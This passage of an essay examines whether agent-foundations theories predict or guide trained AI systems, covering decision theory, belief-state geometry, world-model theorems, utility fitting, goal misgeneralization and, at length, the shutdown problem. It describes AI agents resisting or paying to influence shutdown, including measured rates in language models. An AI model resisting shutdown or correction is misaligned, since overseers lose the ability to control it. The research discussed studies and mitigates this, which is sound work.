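In another 2026 discussion, a commenter who had lectured on agent theory at a university in Tokyo turned the demand for predictions into questions about particular AI systems. The commenter asked whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory or logical induction when it computes a response, whether Gemini updates its beliefs as an infra-Bayesian reasoner would, and whether Claude contains natural abstractions. Theorists have been developing mathematics that supposedly applies to any agent since 2014, the commenter said, and since 2022 they have had machines that can at least imitate agency. Yet in most of the papers the commenter had seen, researchers merely asked the models what they would do in some puzzle, which takes no mathematical theory of agency. The commenter thought it would be exciting to apply the theories properly and succeed,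 or to find out why they don't apply. Someone else suggested starting with a DeepSeek model whose design and training method are public.

These questions are harder to test than they look. Under functional decision theory, an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave one answer or another. The standard puzzle is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. A very good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000. A causal decision theorist still takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

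A model that takes one box might be following either functional decision theory or evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the outcome. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a second puzzle, such as one in which smoking is harmless but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. On the usual analysis, an evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of having the gene.

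| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking gene | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |

Only functional decision theory recommends both taking one box and smoking. But a model that gave both answers might be repeating what it had read, since both puzzles are famous. A better test would disguise the puzzles as unfamiliar tasks that affect the model's score, or look for the theory's calculation inside the network.

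Logical induction poses a deeper problem, because its criterion concerns an endless series of probabilities. Changing the probabilities on any finite number of days does not affect whether the series meets the criterion, because it changes the total winnings of a trader betting at those probabilities by only a limited amount. So no finite record of a model's probabilities, however inaccurate, could show that the model fails the criterion. Testing whether a language model reasons this way would require a version of the criterion that limits how large the model's mistakes can be after a given amount of computation.

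## What theories of agency have predicted about trained networks

### Beliefs in the shape of a fractal

Computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, is easier to test than logical induction. Given a full description of a source of symbols, it specifies what a perfect predictor should believe about that source after each symbol. It covers only how an agent forms beliefs, not its goals or choices.

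The sources in these tests are hidden Markov models, imaginary machines that move at random between hidden states and print a symbol at each move. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the theory with a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. Its hidden state is whichever of the three is due next. Let η be a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Let T(x) be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j. Anyone who sees the symbol x should replace η with

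η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

Suppose someone starts reading at an unknown point and sees a 1. Either the machine was in the state that always prints 1, which has probability 1/3, or it was in the random state and happened to print 1, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first case is twice as likely, so the reader should assign probability 2/3 to the random state coming next and 1/3 to the state that always prints 0. The table shows the correct beliefs after a few short strings.

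| Digits seen | 0 due next | 1 due next | Random digit due next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After either 10 or 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the digit after it is certain to be 1 in the string that began 10 and 0 in the string that began 01. A good predictor therefore has to keep more information than it needs to predict the next digit.

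Shai and colleagues' main test used Mess3, a machine with three hidden states that prints A, B or C. Any belief about which state the machine is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Someone who starts with equal belief in each state should move to 85%, 7.5% and 7.5% after an A. A second A takes them to about 97%, 1% and 1%, while a B takes them to about 36%, 59% and 5%. Each symbol squeezes the triangle towards one corner by a fixed rule, and applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern made of smaller copies of itself. The theory therefore predicts a very detailed pattern of beliefs before anyone trains a network.

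Shai and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in strings of ten symbols. The network represented each position in the string by a list of 64 numbers that every layer adds to. They then used linear regression to look for fixed weights that would turn those numbers into the correct three probabilities. Plotting the result gave the predicted fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the weights to 20% of the data and tested them on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle.

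The picture is not decisive evidence that the network represents beliefs about the hidden states, because a network that represented only its forecast of the next symbol would produce the same picture. In Mess3, the chance that the next symbol is A is about 0.11 + 0.66p, where p is the probability of the first hidden state, and similar formulas hold for B and C. A plot of the next-symbol forecasts is therefore the same fractal on a smaller scale. No linear method can separate beliefs from forecasts here, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026).

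Shai and colleagues also ran a test that does distinguish between the two accounts. It used a machine that prints two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An optimal predictor of this machine moves among 36 beliefs, many of which imply the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-digit forecasts explained only 31%.

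In this test, the regression worked only when it used the numbers from all the layers together. That is compatible with the theory, which requires the information to be somewhere in the network, but not in a particular place or in a form that linear regression can detect. One researcher set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved this task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. The linear form is therefore a discovery about what training produces. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, changes the ideal updates, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) has since amended the theory to account for this.

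Those networks were trained only on the output of one machine. Balcells and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models represent beliefs about a machine that is new to them. They gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which were newly designed. The language models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. On four representative machines, Qwen3.5-9B was eventually about as accurate as a forecaster that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters.

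Balcells and colleagues fitted a regression to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions in each string and tested it on the other 4,000. At the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² was extremely low when the beliefs were shuffled or random. The regression recovered more about beliefs than next-letter forecasts could explain, and the surplus tracked the amount the theory implied. It found no surplus in Mess3, where the theory implies none. They also intervened on the part of the network's activity that the regression had identified. Substituting an unrelated belief made the network's predictions substantially worse, while the other interventions left them about as good as before.

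Balcells and colleagues had selected machines that the models could predict well, but on 10 of the 40, the smallest model did no better than a forecaster that uses only one previous letter. The models' activity also carried more information than expected about beliefs that would have been correct for related machines. Still, the theory made a detailed prediction in advance, a plausible rival made a different one, and the result also held in networks that nobody had trained for the purpose.

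The method works only if the experimenter knows the source's hidden states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends it to interacting agents, again by specifying the process, computing the correct geometry and looking for it in the network. Nobody can do this computation for ordinary text. Shai and colleagues note that even for a realistic board game, the beliefs would have more dimensions than the network has numbers. The network would have to compress them in some way the theory does not yet describe.

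### World models in competent agents

A belief about the present state of the world is different from a model of how actions change it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose criteria for saying that a network has a "world model", but the criteria cover only the state of the world and leave the effects of actions for later. They also require that the model not be a trivial consequence of the network's data or task. For instance, a network whose input already includes a map should not count as having a world model just because it contains that map.

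Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every a, s and s′. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe the current state, that every state is reachable from every other, that there are at least two actions, and that the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching s, taking action a and ending up in s′, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent must be competent, meaning that on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

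Their theorem is that anyone who can observe what such an agent does when given different goals can work out every P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.0068 for one that can handle goals of depth 10,001. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of depth 10,001 reveals P to within about 0.02.

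The proof gives the agent the goal of trying action a in state s ten times, after using its first move to bet on whether s′ will result at most k times or more than k times. If P, the probability that a in s leads to s′, is 0.3, an optimal agent bets on "more than k" when k is 2, which wins 62% of the time, and on "at most k" when k is 3, which wins 65% of the time. An observer who sees it switch at 3 can estimate P as 3/10. A less competent agent may switch somewhat early or late, but one that switched very early or very late would fail too often to count as competent.

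The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that one can infer nothing about any particular P from even perfect behaviour of this kind. For example, if all actions have the same chance of working, every choice is optimal, whatever that chance is.

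Richens and colleagues tested whether the theorem's conclusion also holds for agents that don't meet its assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement through it. They gave the agents goals and used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the probabilities. With a depth setting of 100, the average error was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.032 for agents trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they were not competent in the theorem's sense, but the average error still shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives.

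However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from their training data. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that the experimenters already knew was there. It leaves open the more interesting possibility that a network contains a world model that nobody built into it.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), including Richens, tested this possibility for "model-free" agents, which learn values instead of a model of the world. The value of an action, called a Q-value, is the total future reward that the agent expects after taking it. Suppose an action leads to either x or y, and that for some goal x is worth 10 and y is worth 0. A Q-value of 7 then implies a 70% chance of x. If x and y are worth the same, an observer can't infer the chances from the Q-value and needs the Q-value for another goal, one for which x and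 y differ in worth. Letcher and colleagues proved that Q-values for enough different goals determine every probability, and they wrote an algorithm to find these probabilities.

The method of extracting a model from an agent was tested in three simple standard environments. In FourRooms, where an agent walks around a small grid, one goal was enough for an almost perfect model when moves always worked, four were enough when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 were enough when it could be teleported. In Reacher, where an agent controls a jointed arm, the agent was trained on only four goals, all about position, but the extracted model was accurate even for quantities that had never directly affected the agent's reward. A policy trained entirely inside this model then did nearly as well as possible at reaching particular speeds. Across agents, the rank correlation between performance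 and the accuracy of the extracted model was 0.98.

This is a better test, because someone who thought model-free agents represent only what matters for their rewards would have predicted a worse model. But the method needs the agent's Q-values and reward functions, and a language model ordinarily has no Q-values.

A "world model" in the theorem's sense can also be very unlike what people usually mean by the phrase. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully see their surroundings. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because after its first move the agent can achieve the goals in the proof by wandering at random until it happens to succeed. It has to know which bet is more likely to succeed, but it never has to navigate. Cifuentes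 acknowledges that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that it does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true states.

Richens and colleagues also claim only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it. If the agent is not competent, its behaviour is hard to interpret. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that whenever an agent falls short of its goals, it would be doing well under some inaccurate model of the world. An observer may therefore be unable to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans badly or plans well from false beliefs.

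### Utility functions fitted to language models

In 2021, Yudkowsky predicted that a large network trained on many novel problems would learn to assign weights to features of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that large language models form coherent value systems that get stronger as the models get larger, and suggested that this indicates the "emergence of genuine internal utilities".

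One way to fit a utility function to a language model is to ask it many times to choose between pairs of outcomes, then look for utilities that reproduce the choices. A common formula makes the odds of choosing x over y equal to e^(U(x) − U(y)). Suppose a model chooses a holiday over a bicycle 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), and a bicycle over a mug equally often. The formula then implies that it should choose the holiday over the mug with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If the model chooses the holiday over the mug only half the time, no set of utilities fits its choices well. A model's choices can therefore contradict this version of utility theory, unlike the version in which an agent may care about anything.

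Some apparent consistency is due to chance. If a model has no preferences among three outcomes and chooses between each pair with a single coin toss, six of the eight possible results put the outcomes in a consistent order. Finding that 75% of triples are consistent would therefore be no evidence of coherence.

A bigger problem is that a language model's answer may depend on how the question is asked. A model that tends to pick whichever option comes first, or that changes its answer when the question is in a different language, may not have a preference to measure. Averaging its answers over many wordings might only combine several inconsistent habits into one number. Numbers fitted to one set of questions would be better evidence of a utility function if they predicted the model's choices under new wordings, and especially its actions when nobody has asked about its preferences.

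Imitation of human text could also explain why larger models give more coherent answers. People write as though health is better than illness and a large sum of money is better than a small one. A larger model imitates text more accurately, so its answers should become more consistent even if it has no goals. Growing coherence with scale is therefore not evidence for utility theory over the view that language models repeat human preferences.

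Richens and colleagues doubted that current agents are coherent. Citing experiments by others, they thought these agents do not satisfy the rationality axioms behind the usual theorems, so they avoided those axioms.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies coherence differently, by looking at errors. It asks whether capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. It splits a model's error on a task into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance. The invented examples in this table assume that the right answer is 10.

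| Answers on four attempts | Average squared error | Part due to bias | Part due to variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

On every task and frontier model they measured, the longer the models reasoned and acted, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied by experiment, and they concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

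If a system drifts steadily towards a wrong target, one would expect its error-incoherence, the share of its squared error due to variance, to fall as it takes more steps. Suppose each step adds an average error of 0.1 in the same direction, plus independent random variation with a variance of 1. After 10 steps, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 10, so error-incoherence is 91%. After 1,000 steps, the squared bias is 10,000 and the variance is 1,000, so error-incoherence is 9%. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose instead. For the models they tested, this counts against the idea that failures on long tasks mostly come from consistent pursuit of an unintended goal.

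*Utility Engineering* and Hägele and colleagues don't necessarily contradict each other. A beginner at chess may consistently want to win and still lose in a different way every time. Systematic error doesn't prove that a goal exists, since a clock that is always five minutes fast is biased but has no goal. The expectation that more capable systems will be more coherent was too vague to determine which of these measurements should test it.

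### Power-seeking in theory

The theorems on power-seeking are an attempt to make instrumental convergence precise. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) measures the power of a state, roughly, by how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose the value of each final outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 1/2 on average, one that can choose the better of two gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three gets 3/4.

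A simple case shows why optimal agents often keep their options open. An agent can allow somebody to switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. If the four outcomes have independent random values from the same range, each is equally likely to be the best. So staying on is optimal for three quarters of the possible goals, even though survival isn't part of any of them. If the agent could choose among 99 outcomes by staying on, then staying on would be optimal for 99% of goals.

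The appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that a move can lead to more power and yet be less likely to be optimal, because seeking power can be a detour. In its example, the two states have power 3/4 and 2/3. The claim that optimal policies tend to seek power is therefore not true by definition.

These theorems assume perfectly optimal agents, which trained networks are not. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) partly addresses this by extending the results to nearly optimal agents. Suppose an optimal agent could expect a value of 0.75 from one state and 0.5 from another. An agent that falls short by at most 0.1 would still expect at least 0.65 from the first and at most 0.5 from the second, so the more powerful state remains more valuable.

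But near-optimality is a strong assumption to make about situations that never came up in training. A network could do almost perfectly on its training tasks, where nobody ever tried to switch it off, and still respond badly or arbitrarily when somebody does. The theorems also count possible goals, whereas training produces one of the many networks that would score well on the training tasks. It doesn't pick a goal at random and then produce an agent that is optimal for it. So even if three quarters of all goals favour staying on, it doesn't follow that three quarters of trained networks will resist being switched off.

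The theorems explain why power is useful to most goal-directed agents, but they give no number to compare with the behaviour of an actual network. A prediction would also require knowing whether training produces goals, which goals it tends to produce, and how competently the network pursues them in new situations, none of which the theorems establish. Even if a language model did resist being switched off, that would be weak evidence for the theorems, because the model might be imitating the many stories in which machines do so.

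### Goals that training did not intend

Training is a search for a network that scores well. By 2019, alignment researchers were discussing the possibility that this search could produce a network that does its own searching for ways to achieve some other goal, which they called "mesa-optimization". They argued for this informally, without specifying what the other goal would be or how often the problem would occur.

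Researchers later tested a related claim about behaviour, that a system can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this goal misgeneralization and contrasts it with capability misgeneralization, in which the system becomes incompetent. For example, if a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a game level, an agent may learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin, and nobody will notice until the coin is somewhere else. An agent with goal misgeneralization would then run past the coin and skilfully reach the end of the level, while one with capability misgeneralization might fall into a pit.

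Incompetence and pursuit of the wrong goal may need different remedies. If an agent plans with a model of the world, improving the model should make it more competent. But if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, a better model will help it do so more effectively.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated the problem with agents trained on Procgen, a collection of games that generate endless new levels. The agents failed when the experimenters slightly modified the games, even though Procgen's designers had meant the variety of levels to make agents' skills carry over to new situations. More diverse training could reduce the problem, because it let the agents distinguish the real source of reward from things that usually went with it.

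Ordinary accounts of machine learning predict the same failures without using the concept of a goal. Networks often rely on any feature that correlates with the correct answer in the training data, and they fail when the correlation no longer holds. A network that moves right whenever the path is clear would run past the coin even if it had no representation of a goal and performed no search. These experiments therefore support the claim about behaviour but not the further claim about what happens inside the network.

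*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* offers weaker evidence about a larger model, InstructGPT. This language model gave competent answers to questions its developers hadn't intended it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. The paper reports a conjecture that the model did so because it had learned a more general goal of answering helpfully. But its developers may have mistakenly rewarded such answers, in which case the model was doing what it had been trained to do.

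*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes a sharper prediction than earlier theory. It compares the aim of maximizing the average score over all training levels with the aim of minimizing the largest regret, where regret is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately achieves the first aim but not when it approximately achieves the second.

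An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 100 levels, with the coin at the right-hand end in 99 of them, and the agent scores 1 for getting the coin and 0 otherwise. An agent that always runs right averages 0.99, while one that goes for the coin averages 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce either agent. But the agent that runs right has a regret of 1, the largest possible, on the level where the coin is somewhere else, so training that came close to minimizing the worst regret would not produce it.

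In tests on small grid worlds, the standard method of training on randomly varied levels produced misgeneralized goals, and existing regret-based methods were more robust. This agrees with the theory, though not perfectly, because the regret-based methods didn't always find the policies the theorem describes. Someone who knew only that rare cases need more weight in training would have made a similar prediction, but the theorem also explains why the standard training aim leaves room for the wrong goal and the regret-based aim doesn't.

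### Where the predictions came from

The predictions in these five cases had different origins. The cases are not a random sample, so their success rate does not show how often theories of agency make correct predictions.

The predictions about belief states and world models came from theorems. A theorem about perfect predictors or competent agents applies to a trained network only if training has brought the network close enough to the ideal. In small environments, researchers could check this by comparing the network's performance with the best possible. The theorem about regret is similar, although it concerns training methods rather than what agents are. The power-seeking theorems are just as rigorous, but researchers must learn what sort of goals training produces before they can derive predictions from them.

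Other predictions came from informal concepts. The worry that agents would learn unintended goals came before the experiments that confirmed it, and it helped experimenters decide what to look for. They couldn't use it to predict which wrong goal an agent would learn, so they had to design environments in which a particular mistake was likely. The expectation that capable systems will be coherent was also informal and has had mixed results.

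Researchers fit utility functions to language models after the fact, choosing the numbers to match answers that the model has already given. The amended theory of belief updates also came after the first results about transformers. Shai and colleagues likewise gave an after-the-fact explanation of experiments that had found a representation of the board inside a transformer trained on the game Othello. They pointed out that the position on the board determines the probabilities of all future moves, so it is exactly what an optimal predictor would keep track of.

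A theory fitted in this way can still make predictions. Someone who has worked out a model's utilities from a thousand choices can predict its next hundred, and someone who can explain the Othello result can predict what a network trained on an unfamiliar game will contain.

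## Whether theory has guided the design of AI systems

A theory can predict what a network will contain without changing how anyone builds it. For example, experimenters found fractal patterns of belief in transformers they had trained in the ordinary way. To pass the design standard, a theory has to lead somebody who builds, trains or checks a system to make a better choice than they would have made without it.

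### Degrees of guidance

Theories guide designers to different degrees. In bridge building, a theory of structures might fully specify the design by fixing the dimensions of every beam. It might only constrain the design, by implying that a certain kind of beam can't safely span more than 40 metres. It might provide a warning that soldiers marching in step can set a bridge swaying, but no way to prevent it. Or it might only supply the words "tension" and "compression", which engineers might use to discuss a bridge they would have built the same way anyway.

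A theory can meet the design standard by supplying a specification, a constraint or a warning. A concept that only organizes discussion doesn't meet it until somebody uses the concept to choose between designs. Citations are poor evidence that a theory guided a design, since people often cite theories that agree with decisions they had already made.

Soares has used an example from programming to explain why early guidance might matter. In the early 1970s, the designers of the language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of recording its length at the start. A program that misses the zero continues into other parts of the computer's memory, and such errors were still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares feared that people who don't understand how an AI system reasons would make similar early design mistakes that look small but are very hard to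 undo.

### Dewey's doubts and the simple core

Dewey accepted part of this argument in his 2017 critique. He agreed that AIXI was an unsatisfying account of how an AI should reason, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they can't describe what it is doing in a way that makes them confident in it. But he doubted that HRAD would produce such a description. He saw HRAD as a search for axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning and are desirable in themselves, and he had found no case in which such a description helped with a real system. His main examples of these descriptions were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which is AIXI's method of prediction without the part that chooses actions.

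One of Dewey's reasons for pessimism was the amount of computation required. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, so a computer that tried a billion of them a second as possible programs would need some 80 trillion years to try them all. Engineers would have to approximate, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. Dewey also expected the theory's concepts to fit real systems poorly. Even if somebody managed to describe a network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, the description might be useless for understanding how the network works or fails.

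Dewey gave rough probabilities for these judgments. He put the chance that HRAD would be applicable to advanced AI at about 25%, with a question mark. He gave a mature version of HRAD roughly a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research, and around 10% once he allowed for the other research. He was about 75% confident that other work was more promising, especially work on training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He said that an attempt to apply descriptions of this kind to real systems would be most likely to raise his estimate.

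Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as complexity penalties and searching ahead through a tree of options. He thought Bayesian probability was a better precedent. Machine learning researchers use it to justify methods that never carry out the full Bayesian calculation, and he hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way.

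Yudkowsky had made a stronger version of this claim in 2016, in a passage that Rice and Manheim quote. He expected the techniques people can adapt for a safe AI to have "very simple cores", which could each be explained in about three paragraphs and would seem obvious in hindsight. He thought the complicated parts of the theory would not carry over. He contrasted the simple idea of a causal model with the many difficult theorems the computer scientist Judea Pearl proved about such models. If Yudkowsky is right, someone who searches working systems for AIXI or logical induction will miss whatever influence the theory had.

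This claim is too easy to confirm after the fact, because nearly every theory contains some simple idea that resembles something in a successful system. A fairer test would be to write down the core of a theory in a paragraph before anyone applies it, then give that paragraph to one group of engineers and only a plain description of the problem to another. If the first group builds safer systems, the core is useful for design. A third group, given the whole theory, would show whether the rest of it helps too. That experiment would be expensive, but the history of a single idea can provide similar evidence if researchers can trace each step from the theorem to the trained system.

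### The shutdown problem

The best candidate is work on how to build an agent that people can switch off. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong posed the problem in 2015 and called the agent they wanted "corrigible". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their requirements. The agent should

- tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
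- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it develops.

One early idea was utility indifference, which adds a correction to the agent's utility so that being shut down is always worth as much as carrying on. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 if it keeps running and 4 if somebody presses the shutdown button. A correction of 6 makes the two equal, so the agent has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the wire breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1, the agent does better to leave it broken. Soares and his colleagues found this flaw by analysis. It is a warning in the sense above, because it shows designers that an attractive fix leaves the third requirement unmet.

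Elliott Thornley, a philosopher now at MIT, proved a more general result in 2024. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Suppose the values are again 10 if the button stays unpressed and 4 if it is pressed, and the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to press the button. The options are then worth 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent a press. Thornley's proof relies on a few conditions weaker than the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, while an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to get itself shut down. One of the conditions is that the agent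 cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

The theorem is a reason to look for an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. This is hard if the agent's preferences are complete, which means that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run in which it collects one coin and a long run in which it collects two. It prefers a long run with three coins to one with two, so it must also prefer the long run with three coins to the short run, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown.

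*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes giving up completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a whole course of events up to shutdown. A POST agent prefers three coins to two when both trajectories are long, but it has no preference between any long trajectory and any short one, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

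Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+. The rule covers choices between uncertain options that leave the same trajectory lengths possible. For each option, the agent adds up how well it expects to do given each length, ignoring the probabilities of the lengths. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

In the following invented example, an agent can pay 1 to raise its chance of a long run from 50% to 90%.

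| | Value if the run is short | Value if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected utility | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 50% | 7.5 | 15 |
| Pay to block it | 4 | 9 | 90% | 8.5 | 13 |

An ordinary maximizer gives up resources to block its shutdown button, while an agent that follows Neutrality+ leaves the button alone. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) compare the Neutrality+ agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment.

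This agent would not give up anything to repair a broken shutdown button either, so POST alone does not meet all the requirements that Soares and his colleagues set in 2015. Thornley requires only that the agent shut down when somebody presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

### From the theorem to a reward function

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Training then aims to produce an agent that chooses a trajectory length at random and does as well as it can within that length.

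Their agents move around small grids and collect coins. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown by a few steps. An agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and on attempt i its reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths on all of its first four attempts, then on the fifth it gets 0.9² = 0.81 times the usual reward for another long run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 times for a short one. The agent can't remember or observe its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximizes reward over a series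 of attempts chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

In the 2024 experiments, the agents used a simple learning method on nine grids, one at a time. They learned to be "useful", meaning that they collected most of what was available for the length they chose, and "neutral", meaning that they chose the length at random. Training them did not take many more attempts than training ordinary agents. But an agent trained on a single grid might have memorized it.

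Cullen and colleagues tested whether the behaviour carries over to new grids. They trained neural networks on 976 grids for 100 million steps, using two standard methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids built from designs they had never seen. They also trained language models on written descriptions of such grids, with five courses of action to choose from. When there are two lengths, the ideal score on both measures in the table is 1.

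| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO networks | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C networks | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. An agent would score 0.75 by choosing one of two lengths about 79% of the time, so the PPO and A2C networks still chose quite unevenly. They were also 11% and 18% more useful, respectively, than networks trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from overfitting to the training grids. If so, the gain is a side effect of the randomness and might not appear in other settings.

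These results do not show what the agents would do about a real shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that presses a delay button half the time in training need not resist shutdown half the time in use, because the training grids are unusual in leaving nothing to chance. In the wider world, every action leaves the length of the run uncertain, and under Neutrality+ the agent would then never give something up to change the chances of a longer or shorter run. But random choices in a grid lead to this behaviour only if the agent meets further conditions, which they expect advanced agents to satisfy but which the training does not impose.

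A later summary on LessWrong, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a more direct test, in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability that they would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for the Qwen model and from 0.53 to zero for the Llama model.

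The training had a large effect in a situation it had not covered, but Neutrality+ implies that the probability of paying should be zero. A system that samples its actions from the trained Qwen model's probabilities would still pay to influence its shutdown three times in ten, although one that always takes its most likely action would almost never do so. The models also only answered questions about a choice, so nobody yet knows how an agent trained this way would behave in a long task on a real computer.

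The first half of the design standard is clearly met. An engineer who had not met the problem with complete preferences would be very unlikely to reward an agent for being unpredictable about how long it runs. The core idea also fits in a paragraph, as Yudkowsky said it would, and the training code contains none of the proofs about lotteries. The evidence for the second half comes from toy settings, and Cullen and colleagues call experiments in larger and more realistic environments a priority.

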